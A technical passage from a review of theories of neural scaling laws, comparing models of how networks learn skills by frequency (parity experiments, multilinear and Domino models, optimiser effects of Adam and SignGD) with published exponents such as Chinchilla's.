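Michaud and colleagues counted a task as learned when its test loss fell below 0.1 bits, a tenth of the starting value. By this measure, rare tasks needed fewer relevant examples than common ones, contrary to the assumption that all tasks need the same number. Under that assumption, the hundredth task would have taken about 630 times as long to learn as the first, but an exponent of 0.81 makes it only about 185 times as long, so it needed less than a third as many relevant examples. One likely reason is that Adam makes the updates for rare tasks larger than plain gradient descent would. The networks may also have reused something from the common tasks, in which case the learning times would not be independent. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

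The assumption fits another experiment better. Nam and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on five parity tasks, and the time at which it began to learn each one was close to proportional to 1/p_k. But the frequencies of their tasks covered only about a 21-fold range, compared with a 6,000-fold range among the 500 tasks, and they measured when learning began instead of when it ended.

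Michaud and colleagues attribute the high step exponent to these shorter learning times, but they can't be the whole explanation. If learning times are proportional to p_k^−0.81, the predicted exponent rises from 0.29 to 0.35, which is less than half of the way to the measured value.

Much of the rest could come from the number of tasks. The derivation of the scaling laws assumes an endless list of skills, and the experiment had 500. With M tasks in total, the unlearned share after n tasks is proportional to

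n^−α − M^−α

and not to n^−α alone. The second term matters a great deal when α is small. For α = 0.4 and M = 500, it roughly halves the unlearned share after 100 tasks, so the loss falls too steeply. Between the tenth task and the hundredth, the step exponent would be about 0.44 even if learning times were exactly proportional to 1/p_k. An exponent of 0.81 for the learning times would raise it further, to 0.54, so over this stretch the two effects together more than close the gap. How much each contributes depends on which part of the curve one fits. Nam and colleagues found the same distortion in their simplified model when the number of skills was finite and α was small.

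The length of the list hardly matters at larger values of α. For α = 1, the same calculation gives about 0.53 instead of 0.50. Michaud and colleagues found step exponents consistently above the prediction as they varied α, so the shorter learning times probably do contribute. The optimiser's settings also affect the exponents. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with four settings of Adam. The exponents for both steps and parameters changed, and no setting matched the theory exactly.

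The data-scaling results support the assumed threshold of τ relevant examples per skill better than the measured exponent suggests. A network that trains repeatedly on a fixed set can begin to do worse on new examples of some tasks while it is still learning others, and early stopping then ends the run before it has learned everything it could. This is closely related to grokking, which Barak and colleagues also observed on single parity tasks with small training sets. When Michaud and colleagues also counted the tasks that networks learned after the stopping point, the number learned was roughly proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), as predicted. They attribute the mismatch in the loss to early stopping and to not discouraging memorisation during training. The finite list of tasks would also have made the data curves too steep, especially for small α, where they found the largest discrepancy.

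Nam and colleagues estimate τ. In their version, with five tasks and 32 task bits, networks needed about 800 examples of a task to learn it. With far fewer, the networks learned even less of the task than the simplified model predicted. Nam and colleagues speculate that a network may treat a few examples of a rare task as noise in the common ones. If so, τ for one skill would depend on the other skills in the dataset, and the skills would not be fully independent even in this experiment.

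The parameter exponent is harder to explain. A finite list should push it above α, most strongly when α is small, but the measured exponent was below α in that range. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network's size affects how well it trains as well as how many skills it can hold. Results on single parity tasks give this some support, since Barak and colleagues found that adding neurons made unusually slow runs less common. A wide network might therefore learn more tasks in 200,000 steps for reasons unrelated to capacity.

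The assumption that every skill takes up equal capacity is also doubtful. Allowing four neurons per task described Nam and colleagues' results fairly well, apart from the occasional networks that favoured rarer tasks. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that, on artificial tasks with power-law frequencies, networks learned the tasks in order of usefulness and close to the predicted widths as they grew from 8 to 128 neurons wide. But when frequencies fell steeply from one task to the next, the networks used part of the extra width to improve further on the common tasks instead of learning rarer ones. The capacity a skill takes up may therefore depend on how common it is and how much room the network has.

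### From parity to ordinary text

The parity experiments show that the mechanism behind the quantization hypotheses is possible. Michaud and colleagues chose the tasks and their frequencies, but not the order in which the networks learned them. If the networks had improved on all 500 tasks at once, or learned them in an order unrelated to frequency, the theory would have had a serious problem even in the case most favourable to it. The mismatched exponents are a smaller problem, because they mostly concern how skills translate into steps, examples and parameters.

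Experiments of this kind cannot show that natural data has the same structure, because their design fixes the list of skills, the power law in skill frequencies and the rule that each example needs only one skill. Ordinary text has no control bits, so a language model must also work out which skills a passage requires. Sparse parity is also an extreme task, because knowing only two of the three relevant bits gives no information about the answer. By contrast, a network learning which words tend to follow "strong" can lower its loss a little with every improvement in its estimates.

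Partway through training on parity tasks, most examples have a loss close to either zero or one bit, depending on whether the network has learned the task. Michaud and colleagues found no such split among the token losses of the Pythia models. The simplest version of the theory, in which each example depends on one skill and every skill lowers the loss by the same amount, therefore describes the parity tasks but not ordinary text. Skills in language models could still be discrete, since intermediate losses would also appear if some tokens were polygenic, meaning they depend on several skills, or if skills lowered the loss by different amounts.

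## Why gradient descent learns frequent skills first

All the parity tasks were equally hard and saved the same loss per example, yet the networks still learned the common ones first. The order comes from averaging. If each example needs one skill, the mean loss is Σ p_k·ℓ_k, and its gradient is

∇L = Σ p_k·∇ℓ_k

In a batch of 1,000 examples, about 100 need a skill with a use frequency of 0.1, and about one needs a skill with a frequency of 0.001. If an example of either skill pushes equally hard on the weights, the average push towards learning the common skill is 100 times as strong.

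Averaging explains why rare skills progress slowly, but not why a network seems to make no progress on a skill for a long time and then learns it fairly quickly. It also doesn't show that learning time is exactly proportional to 1/p_k, which Michaud and colleagues assumed when they derived the step exponent. Settling either point requires solving equations for a whole training run, which is usually impossible for real networks. Nam and colleagues therefore built a much simpler model that they could solve.

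### A solvable model

The model represents each parity task by a function g_k. On inputs that belong to task k, g_k is +1 or −1, depending on the parity of the relevant bits. On all other inputs it is 0. The correct answer is S·Σ g_k, where S sets the size of the answers, and the model's output is

f = Σ a_k·b_k·g_k

Each skill has only two adjustable weights, a_k and b_k. Their product R_k is the skill strength, which starts near 0 and reaches S when the model has fully learned the skill. The functions g_k are built in, so the model doesn't have to learn which bits matter. The product imitates a two-layer network, in which a signal passes through one weight after another. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that two-layer linear networks break down into pairs of this kind.

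Nam and colleagues measure loss by half the mean squared error instead of cross-entropy. Only g_k is non-zero on task k's inputs, so the loss is

L = ½·Σ p_k·(S − R_k)²

If the training steps are very small, gradient descent changes the two weights at the rates

da_k/dt = η·p_k·b_k·(S − R_k)

db_k/dt = η·p_k·a_k·(S − R_k)

Each weight grows at a speed proportional to the other. If they start equal they stay equal, and the product rule gives

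dR_k/dt = 2·η·p_k·R_k·(S − R_k)

This is the logistic equation, familiar from populations that grow until they exhaust their food supply. Growth is slow at first because both weights are small, and slow at the end because little error remains. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

R_k(t) = S / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1)·e^(−2ηp_kSt))

The skill reaches half strength when the second term in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

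t_½ = ln(S/R_k(0) − 1) / (2ηp_kS)

With S = 1, η = 1 and a starting strength of 0.01, the numerator is ln 99, or about 4.6. A skill with a frequency of 0.1 reaches half strength after about 23 steps, and one with a frequency of 0.01 after about 230.

The transition from 10 to 90 per cent of full strength takes ln 81 / (2ηp_kS) steps. The ratio of this time to the delay before half strength is ln 81 / ln(S/R_k(0) − 1), which doesn't depend on p_k. A rare skill therefore follows the same curve as a common one, stretched in time.

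| Use frequency | Starting strength | Steps to half strength | Steps from 10 to 90 per cent | Width divided by delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 23 | 22 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 230 | 220 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.000001 | 69 | 22 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 691 | 220 | 0.32 |

A smaller starting strength makes the jump look sharper because it lengthens the wait before the jump, while the jump itself still takes the same number of steps.

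The delay arises because each skill's strength is the product of two weights. If each skill had a single weight w_k that started at zero, its strength would be S·(1 − e^(−ηp_kt)), which rises fastest at the start. Common skills would still come first (half strength after 7 steps for a frequency of 0.1 and 69 for 0.01), but there would be no plateau. Real networks may behave a little like this early in training, in what Zhao describes as a lazy phase, when their internal features have barely moved. So averaging is enough to explain the order, but in this model the sudden appearance of a skill also requires two layers.

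In this model, R_k depends on time only through p_k·t, so if all skills start at the same strength, the time to learn a skill is exactly proportional to 1/p_k. The step exponent α/(α+1) then follows without a separate assumption about learning times.

The model also shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between size and training time. Nam and colleagues define compute as C = N·T, where N is the number of skills the model has room for and T is the number of steps. The best choice is to train just long enough to learn the last skill that fits. A larger model would have room for skills it never gets to, and a smaller one would run out of skills to learn. This means that T is proportional to N^(α+1) and C to N^(α+2), so

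L ∝ N^−α ∝ C^−α/(α+2)

For α = 1, ten times the compute is enough to learn 2.2 times as many skills and train for 4.6 times as many steps, which divides the loss by 2.2.

### Where independence enters

The equation for R_k contains no other skill's strength because no two of the functions g_k are ever non-zero on the same input. Suppose instead that skills j and k share some inputs, and let c be the average of g_j·g_k over all examples. The squared error then contains an extra term, c·(S − R_j)·(S − R_k), and the equation for skill j becomes

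dR_j/dt = 2·η·R_j·(p_j·(S − R_j) + c·(S − R_k))

If S = 1, p_j = 0.01 and c = 0.005, the bracket is about 0.015 while both skills are weak, so skill j grows 1.5 times as fast as it would alone. This speedup disappears once the model has learned skill k. If c were −0.005, skill j would grow at half speed until the model learned skill k. Either way, the time to learn one skill depends on the other. Skills that share inputs don't affect each other if c happens to be zero, but disjoint inputs guarantee that c is zero for any training set, however small.

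The skills in the model are also separate by design, because each has its own two weights. If all skills shared the weight a, learning a common skill would increase a and speed up the learning of rarer ones.

A real network trained on parity tasks has shared weights and no built-in skill functions. Nam and colleagues suggest that it may still behave as if its skills were separate, because learning happens in stages. If the network finishes learning one skill before it makes much progress on the next, the two have little chance to interfere.

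Learning in separate stages is plausible for a handful of skills but not for a long list. With α = 0.6 and a starting strength of one millionth, the solvable model takes each of the first three skills to 95 per cent of full strength before the next one reaches 5 per cent. The fourth is still below 95 per cent when the fifth reaches 5 per cent. Further down the list, neighbouring skills have increasingly similar frequencies, so their curves overlap more. To keep all 500 tasks of Michaud and colleagues' experiment in separate stages at α = 0.4, the starting strength would have to be below 10^−900. If hundreds of skills do have separate learning times in a network, there must be another reason.

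### Tests on networks that have to find the skills

Nam and colleagues tested the model on a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons, trained by stochastic gradient descent on five parity tasks with α = 0.6. To allow for the time a real network takes to find the relevant bits, they multiplied every g_k by a constant B between 0 and 1, which multiplies the speed of learning by B². They fitted B to a network trained on only one task and found B² = 1/22, so having to find the relevant bits made learning about 22 times slower.

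They then kept this constant and predicted the learning curves for all five tasks. The fifth task should take about 13 times (5^1.6) as long to appear as the first. The predicted starting times matched those of the real network, but the network finished learning later than predicted because it spread each skill over several neurons that learned at different speeds.

The factor of 13 would follow from any theory in which learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, so it isn't specific evidence for the multilinear model. The evidence for separate learning times is that the constant carried over from one task to five.

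In the transformer experiment, α was 0.9 and a task counted as having appeared once it reached 5 per cent of full strength. The match with 1/p_k needed no calibration there, because a constant that slows every task equally does not change the ratios.

Nam and colleagues had to extend the model to predict the effects of data and width. With its built-in functions, it can learn a skill from one example, whereas the real network needed about 800. They therefore split each g_k into D_c = 800 components that the model has to fit from data. After unlimited training on d_k examples of a task, its strength is

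R_k = S·(1 − √(1 − d_k/D_c)) for d_k < D_c, and S otherwise

With half the necessary examples, a skill reaches only 29 per cent of full strength. At the frequencies in this experiment, the most common task should need a dataset of about 1,350 examples in total, and the fifth most common about 17,700. The predictions roughly matched the network's results, except for tasks with very few examples.

The width version is weaker support for the theory because it assumes the order instead of deriving it. It gives each skill four components and fills them in order of frequency until the neurons run out. Real networks mostly followed the same order, which shows that the assumption is reasonable but doesn't explain why it holds. This experiment also used Adam, because narrow networks easily get stuck under plain stochastic gradient descent.

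### Proofs for shallow networks

Nam and colleagues assumed in their equations that skills are independent. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) derives approximate independence for two-layer networks that have to discover their skills. The input is a list of d independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve. The correct answer is a sum of many terms, each of which depends on the input along only one direction, and the network has to find these directions. Each term is a skill, with a strength that sets how much it contributes to the answer.

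Every term contributes to every example, so the skills are equally frequent. Differences in strength have a similar effect to differences in frequency, because a stronger term produces a larger gradient. If the strength of term k is proportional to k^(−β), the network learns that term's direction after a time proportional to k^β, apart from logarithmic factors. For β above ½, the loss falls with time t as t^(−(2β−1)/β) until the network's width limits it.

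The jumps are sharper than in the multilinear model. Let u be the squared cosine of the angle between a neuron and the direction it will eventually learn. At the start u is tiny, typically around 1/d. For one choice of the function that shapes each term, it grows approximately as

du/dt = 8·a·u², so u(t) = 1 / (1/u(0) − 8at)

where a is the term's strength. With a = 1 and u(0) = 0.001, the neuron finds its direction at about t = 125. At t = 100, u has only reached 0.005. In this case the delay is proportional to 1/u(0), so a neuron that starts with twice the overlap needs half the time. In the multilinear model, doubling a starting strength of 0.01 shortens the delay by only 15 per cent. A lucky start can therefore change the order more easily here. Ren and colleagues show that the network learns terms in order of a combination of strength and starting overlap, and that strength sets the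 broad pattern when there are enough neurons.

The skills become nearly independent for two reasons. First, neurons that start very small hardly affect one another. Second, once a neuron has aligned with a term, it quickly grows to match that term's strength. This removes the term from the remaining error, so gradient descent no longer moves other neurons towards it.

The proof needs fairly strict conditions. The directions must be at right angles, and their number can be at most a small power of d. The network must start from tiny weights, use a small learning rate and have somewhat more neurons than directions to learn. The function that shapes the terms must be symmetric and have no linear or quadratic component, so neurons get very little training signal at first. Earlier proofs for many directions mostly either required all directions to have equal strength or gave training times that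 grew exponentially with the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest.

Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025) study the quadratic case, which this proof excludes, in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*. In that case the neurons keep influencing one another, so the equations do not separate. The paper instead uses simpler, decoupled systems to bound the network's progress from above and below. The network still learns the directions one after another, each at a time inversely proportional to its strength, and the loss follows the same power law.

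This result shows that skills can have separate learning times without having separate parts in the network. In a quadratic network, a rotation can mix the neurons without changing any output, so no single neuron corresponds to a particular skill. The proof has two limits. For strengths that give a decaying power law, the version with exact gradients covers only a fixed number of neurons in the learning network as the input grows. The version for stochastic gradient descent uses a variant of the algorithm that keeps the neurons at right angles.

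These proofs show that sequential learning and smooth scaling do not require built-in skills, but they support the frequency account only indirectly, because frequency and strength are not interchangeable. If each skill in the multilinear model has its own answer size S_k, its learning speed depends mainly on p_k·S_k, while learning it reduces the loss by ½·p_k·S_k². Suppose two skills have a starting strength of 0.01. Learning the first, with p = 0.1 and S = 1, reduces the loss by 0.05, and it reaches half strength at step 23. Learning the second, with p = 0.02 and S = 3, reduces the loss by 0.09, but it reaches half strength only at step 47, so gradient descent learns the less useful skill first. Even when skills are completely independent, their sizes must be similar or increase with frequency for gradient descent to follow the order of usefulness that QH2 requires.

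The exponents also depend on whether skills differ in frequency or in strength. Suppose the loss saved by skill k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)). If this decline comes from frequency, the step exponent is α/(α+1). If it comes from strength, the strengths fall only as k^(−(α+1)/2), and the exponent at a fixed learning rate is twice as large. But learning weaker terms reliably from single random examples requires a smaller learning rate. When Ren and colleagues adjust the rate to the length of the training run, the exponent returns to α/(α+1), so an exponent measured with a tuned learning rate may not show whether frequency or strength is responsible.

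### Difficulty instead of frequency

Skills may also differ in how hard they are to find. The calibrated multilinear model could represent this with a separate constant B_k for each skill, which would make learning times proportional to 1/(p_k·B_k²). A skill that is ten times rarer than another, but whose B_k² is 20 times larger, would then be learned in half the time.

Gokhale (2023), in *The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks*, derives power-law scaling from differences in difficulty alone. He describes training as a walk between algorithms that the network might implement, some of which give better predictions than others. To reach a better algorithm, the network often has to cross a barrier of worse ones. Borrowing from the physics of glass, he assumes that the waiting time grows exponentially with the barrier's height h, as τ = τ_0·e^h in suitable units, and that high barriers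 are exponentially rare, so that a barrier exceeds h with probability e^−μh. The probability of waiting longer than τ is then

P(wait > τ) = (τ/τ_0)^−μ

This derivation produces a power law from two exponentials and does not depend on how often a skill is needed. Gokhale also assumes that the error is inversely proportional to the number of barriers crossed. For μ below 1, the time to cross n barriers is proportional to n^(1/μ), so the error falls as the number of training steps to the power −μ. Data scaling has the same exponent. The quantization hypotheses also predict equal exponents for data and steps, so finding them equal would not distinguish between the two accounts.

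In this form, the account has a serious problem because it predicts a loss curve with a few large steps instead of a smooth decline. Gokhale estimates that μ must be about 0.1 to match language models. Because the network crosses barriers one at a time, with μ this small it would spend, on average, at least 90 per cent of a long run stuck at one barrier.

The curve becomes smooth if the network works on many equally common skills at once, each behind its own barrier. The share of skills still unlearned after t steps is then the probability that crossing a barrier takes more than t steps, which gives the same power law. So a smooth power law in training time doesn't show that skill frequencies follow a power law, or even that they differ.

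If skills are equally common and take up equal room in the network, the loss should fall linearly with the number of parameters until no skills are left to learn. A power law in parameters requires a further assumption. Gokhale derives the power law from the shape of the graph of algorithms and the way the network moves across it, but this adds two constants that nobody has measured, so the account could fit almost any parameter exponent. He also acknowledges that he assumed an exponential distribution of barriers to fit the phenomenon, though he hopes researchers could eventually derive it from the weights.

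The parity tasks were equally hard, so differences in difficulty can't explain why some took longer to learn than others. The cause is less clear in natural text, where skills probably differ in both frequency and difficulty, and a skill's difficulty may also change once the network has learned others. To separate the two effects, experimenters would have to change how often a skill occurs while keeping the skill itself the same. If frequency controls learning time, a skill made ten times rarer should take about ten times as long to learn with plain gradient descent, and less than that with an optimiser such as Adam, which enlarges small updates.

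## How skills compete for updates during training

Liu and colleagues trained a small two-layer network with Adam on two unrelated sparse parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn as the common one, rather than about ten times as long. The network made little progress on the rarer task until it had finished learning the common one, and then improved rapidly. Liu and colleagues call this pattern the Domino effect.

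The short learning time alone is consistent with the claim that skills have separate learning times, because Adam enlarges small updates and could do so for the rare task whether or not the common one was present. The delay is harder to reconcile with the claim. If each task had its own learning time, we would not expect the network to start improving on one just as it finished learning the other.

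### Why the larger gradient decides

Liu and colleagues explain the delay with SignGD, an optimiser that keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate:

w ← w − η·sign(∂L/∂w)

SignGD moves every weight by the same distance η at each step, however small its gradient. Adam becomes SignGD when both of its running averages are switched off, so researchers often use SignGD as a simple model of Adam.

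Suppose a network has four weights and two skills to learn. Learning skill A requires moving the weights in the directions (+1, −1, +1, +1), and learning skill B requires (+1, +1, −1, +1). The two directions are at right angles, so moving along one doesn't affect progress on the other. If A's gradient has strength 0.9 and B's has strength 0.1, the total push on the weights is (1.0, −0.8, 0.8, 1.0). Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to these numbers, which include B's full contribution, so it makes the same progress on B as it would without A. SignGD keeps only their signs, giving (+1, −1, +1, +1), which is exactly A's direction. Two weights then move the right way for B and two move the wrong way, so the network makes no progress on B.

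Once the network has nearly learned A and the strength of A's gradient has fallen to 0.05, the total push is (0.15, 0.05, −0.05, 0.15), and all four signs match B's. In a larger network the coordinates differ in size, so the weaker gradient determines some of the signs from the start and the switch is more gradual.

### The Geometry model

Liu and colleagues built three models of this competition, each simpler than the one before. The Geometry model represents a network by its list of weights θ, and gives each skill k a direction t_k of length 1 in the space of weights. The skill level is the distance that the weights have moved in that direction since the start of training:

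s_k = (θ − θ_0)·t_k

It is 0 at the start and 1 when the network has fully learned the skill. With squared error, the loss is

L = Σ p_k·(1 − s_k)²

The model therefore assumes that loss is additive and that skill levels depend linearly on the weights. If there are no more skills than weights, Liu and colleagues also set the directions at right angles. Plain gradient descent then gives

ds_k/dt = 2·η·p_k·(1 − s_k)

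where no other skill appears, and learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, as in the multilinear model.

They ran the model with 1,000 weights and two skills, whose frequencies were 0.5 and 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.95 and 0.05. The table shows how the ratio of the two skills' learning times changed as the frequencies moved apart.

| Optimiser | Learning time of the rarer skill divided by that of the common one |
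|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient descent | grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of frequencies |
| Adam | grows, but more slowly than the ratio of frequencies |
| SignGD | levels off at 2 |

In all three cases, the loss is additive, neither skill is a prerequisite for the other, and the skills' directions don't overlap. Skills that are independent in these ways can evidently still affect when each other is learned, because the optimiser can make them dependent.

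The model explains the parity experiment only in part. That experiment used Adam, but in the Geometry model the Domino effect was clear with SignGD and not with Adam. A network learning parity also has to find the relevant bits, and the model leaves this step out. The delay largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues split a network so that two other tasks shared no weights, which is better evidence that sharing weights causes it.

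Competition between skills can also explain plateaus. In the multilinear model, a skill plateaus because its two weights start out small, even if there is nothing else to learn. In the Geometry model with SignGD, a rare skill plateaus because a more common skill almost entirely determines the signs of the gradient.

### The Resource model

The second model drops the individual weights and treats the updates as a limited resource that the skills share. Let u_k = 1 − s_k be the part of skill k still to be learned. The gradient for skill k has a size of p_k·u_k, and the skill's share of the updates depends on how large this is compared with all the others:

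du_k/dt = −η·p_k·u_k / (Σ p_j·u_j + N_0)

The constant N_0 stands for updates that benefit no skill, and η is now an effective learning rate that also depends on the number of weights.

Dividing the equation for one skill by the equation for another removes the shared denominator, and it follows that u_k^(1/p_k) has the same value C for every skill at any given moment. C starts at 1 and falls towards 0. With n skills in total, the time to reach a given C is

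t = (n − Σ C^(p_j) − N_0·ln C) / η

With two skills of frequencies 0.9 and 0.1 and no waste, the network has learned 90 per cent of the common skill when C^0.9 = 0.1, so C is about 0.077. The rare skill then has u = C^0.1, or about 0.77, and the time is 2 − 0.10 − 0.77 = 1.13, in units of 1/η. The rare skill reaches 90 per cent when C^0.1 = 0.1. By then almost nothing of the common skill is left to learn, so the time is 2 − 0.10 = 1.90. The rare skill therefore takes about 1.7 times as long as the common one. If the skills were learned separately, in times proportional to 1/p_k, it would take 9 times as long.

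| Frequencies | Common skill 90% learned | Rare skill 90% learned | Ratio | Ratio with times proportional to 1/p_k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.90 | 1.7 | 9 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.92 | 1.90 | 2.1 | 99 |

Either skill alone would reach 90 per cent after 0.90 units, whatever its frequency. Making the rare skill rarer barely delays it. The ratio rises mainly because the common skill reaches 90 per cent in closer to the time it would take alone, while the rare skill is learned only after the common one.

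Waste makes frequency matter more. With N_0 = 0.1 and frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the two times become 1.38 and 4.20, a ratio of about 3. If N_0 is much larger than the total gradient, the denominator is nearly constant and the ratio approaches 9, as under plain gradient descent. In a long list of skills, even a small amount of waste should restore learning times proportional to 1/p_k for the rarest ones, because the last term in the formula for t adds N_0·ln 10/p_k to the time for skill k to reach 90 per cent. For very rare skills, this term is much larger than the others.

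Liu and colleagues chose N_0 to fit the Geometry model, and found that the same value still worked when they changed the number of skills or the distribution of frequencies. Smaller learning rates lowered N_0, because skills already learned fluctuated less, while smaller batches and added noise raised it. This suggests that N_0 reflects the optimiser rather than the data, so whether skills have separate learning times may depend on training settings such as the batch size.

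### The Domino model

The third model is the limiting case with no waste and with each skill vastly more common than the next. The most common skill then receives all the updates until the network has learned it. The next one follows, and each takes the same time t_0 = 1/η. The level of skill k is

- 0 until time (k − 1)·t_0
- t/t_0 − (k − 1) from then until time k·t_0
- 1 afterwards.

Frequency determines only the order in which the network learns skills, because once the network starts learning a rare skill, it takes no longer than a common one. With α = 1, the network learns the hundredth skill at 100·t_0. If learning times were proportional to 1/p_k, that skill would take 10,000 times as long as the first.

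After S steps the network has learned about S/t_0 skills, so the loss above the floor is proportional to S^−α. The step exponent is therefore α_S = α, instead of the α/(α+1) that follows from separate learning times. The parameter exponent is α in both cases. (Liu and colleagues write α for what is α+1 here, and in one passage they swap the labels on the two step exponents.)

This exponent also holds for less extreme frequencies. In the Resource model with no waste, an endless list of skills and α = 1, the time to learn 90 per cent of skill k is about 2.7·k units, which is still proportional to k even though the learning of neighbouring skills overlaps considerably. In simulations of the Geometry model with up to ten skills, Liu and colleagues saw clear dominoes only when frequencies fell steeply, and then only for the first few skills. The other learning curves were smoother.

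### More skills than dimensions

All this assumes that every skill can have a direction at right angles to the others, which is impossible when skills outnumber weights. Liu and colleagues suspect that language models are in this position. The overlap between two skills is then c_jk = t_j·t_k, which is positive if learning one helps the other and negative if it hurts. Under plain gradient descent the equation for skill j becomes

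ds_j/dt = 2·η·Σ c_jk·p_k·(1 − s_k)

so its learning time depends on the other skills even without SignGD. In the multilinear model, skills affected each other if they shared inputs. Here sharing weights is enough.

Suppose skill j has a frequency of 0.01 and an overlap of −0.1 with a skill of frequency 0.5. At the start, skill j's own gradient contributes 0.01 to the sum and the common skill contributes −0.05, so skill j gets worse. It starts to recover only once the network has learned about 80 per cent of the common skill. Random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, positive or negative, so even in a fairly large network, interference from the most common skills could outweigh the gradient of a rare one.

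Some skills never recover. In the most extreme case, the network has a single weight θ, skill A requires moving it to +1, and skill B requires moving it to −1. With frequencies of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is

L = 0.9·(1 − θ)² + 0.1·(1 + θ)²

which is lowest at θ = 0.8. The average loss falls from 1 to 0.36, but the loss on B's examples rises from 1 to 3.24. A also stops at a level of 0.8, so neither skill is simply present or absent.

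Liu and colleagues saw both effects in simulations with 10 weights and up to 100 skills. The model never learned some skills, did worse than random guessing on others, and improved on some only after getting worse. The Resource model reproduced these learning curves well once the overlaps were added. The simulated model also did not always learn skills in order of frequency. With 40 skills, noisy gradients and the Lion optimiser, it learned some rarer skills while failing to learn more common ones.

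### Adam and rare words

Language models have to predict many words that are individually rare but together make up much of the text. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the data. The model improved on every group when trained with Adam, but made little or no progress on the rarest groups with stochastic gradient descent.

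Rare words may also be harder to predict, so the researchers tested frequency separately on images of handwritten digits. They started with the ten original classes, which had about 5,000 images each, and added about 10,000 new classes of five images each by copying old images and putting a barcode in the corner. Gradient descent learned the original dataset easily. On the enlarged one, it made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half the data, while Adam learned both halves. The same gap appeared in a linear model with random inputs unrelated to the classes. In that setup, no class was inherently harder than another, so frequency very likely caused the gap.

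A simple case shows why a higher learning rate doesn't solve the problem. If each class k has its own weight w_k and a loss of ½·w_k², gradient descent on the weighted average gives

w_k(t) = (1 − η·p_k)^t·w_k(0)

A learning rate far above 1/p_1 makes learning the most common class unstable, so that class limits how fast the network can learn all the others. Skills can therefore affect one another's learning times under plain gradient descent too, if adding a very common skill forces the experimenter to lower the learning rate.

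For a simple linear classifier, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on class k falls in proportion to 1/(p_k·t) under gradient descent, but exponentially under sign descent (another name for SignGD), at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency. In the Domino effect, by contrast, the rare skill is learned later even with SignGD. The results differ because each class in the proof has its own input coordinate, so different classes can determine the signs of the updates to different weights. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that this setup favours sign descent.

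Liu and colleagues showed that layout matters, using a loss with four parts multiplied by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. When each part depended on its own weight, SignGD reduced all four at the same pace. When they rotated the problem so that every part depended on all four weights, SignGD reduced them one after another. The rotation did not affect plain gradient descent.

| Optimiser and layout | Order of learning | Time to learn skill k | Separate learning times? |
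|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, directions at right angles | by frequency | proportional to 1/p_k | yes |
| SignGD, each skill on its own weights | all together | about the same for every skill | yes |
| SignGD, skills spread over shared weights, no waste | by frequency | roughly proportional to k | no |

A network can therefore learn its skills at separate times without learning them in order of frequency. Training a real network with Adam probably falls somewhere between these cases, because some weights are used mostly for one word, such as those in the final layer that produce its score, while many others are used for a wide range of predictions.

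Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, calculated how rare words affect the number of training steps needed. A bigram model predicts the next token from the current one alone, and theirs has one weight for every pair of tokens. If token frequencies fall as 1/k, as in Zipf's law, gradient descent needs about ½·d^(1−ε) steps to reduce the error to a fraction ε of its starting value, where d is the size of the vocabulary. Sign descent needs a number of steps proportional to √d. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and ε = 0.1, the formulas give about 5,700 steps for gradient descent and 210 for sign descent. Experiments on web text roughly matched these predictions.

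Sign descent's advantage over gradient descent depends on the long tail of token frequencies. If frequencies are proportional to k^−(α+1) with α above 0, the error under gradient descent falls as t^(−α/(α+1)), the same step exponent as under the quantization hypotheses, and the size of a large vocabulary no longer matters. Sign descent still needs more steps as the vocabulary grows. In Kunstner and Bach's model, no two pairs of tokens share a weight, so the results provide little evidence about competition between skills. The frequencies are also those of words rather than skills, and a skill such as making verbs agree helps to predict many different words.

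If rare skills fall behind because they get too little gradient, giving their examples more weight should help. Kunstner and colleagues found that increasing the weight of rare classes can speed up stochastic gradient descent. Since nobody can label tokens by skill, Liu and colleagues used high loss as a rough sign of a rare skill, and gave high-loss tokens extra weight while training GPT-2 small for 10,000 steps. The extra weight helped most when it was applied only for the first 2,000 steps. Applying it for longer reduced the benefit and could even slow training, which they attribute to tokens that are unpredictable however well the model is trained.

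### Predicted and published exponents

Assuming separate learning times gives the same parameter exponent as the Domino model but a different step exponent, so published scaling laws should in principle show which is right. Liu and colleagues use data exponents in place of step exponents, which is reasonable when training makes a single pass over the data.

Michaud and colleagues took published exponents from a 2023 compilation of earlier studies and found them too messy to settle whether their prediction was right. But in most of the results from one large study, by Rosenfeld and colleagues, the data exponent was smaller than the parameter exponent, as the quantization hypotheses predict.

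In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla law to more than 400 language models and obtained exponents of about 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered 240 of these results from the colours and positions of points in a published figure. They refitted the same formula and obtained 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the models instead of adding them up.

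| Models | Parameter exponent | Data or step exponent | Predicted by separate learning times | Predicted by the Domino model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.253 | 0.339 |
| Chinchilla, refitted | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.258 | 0.348 |
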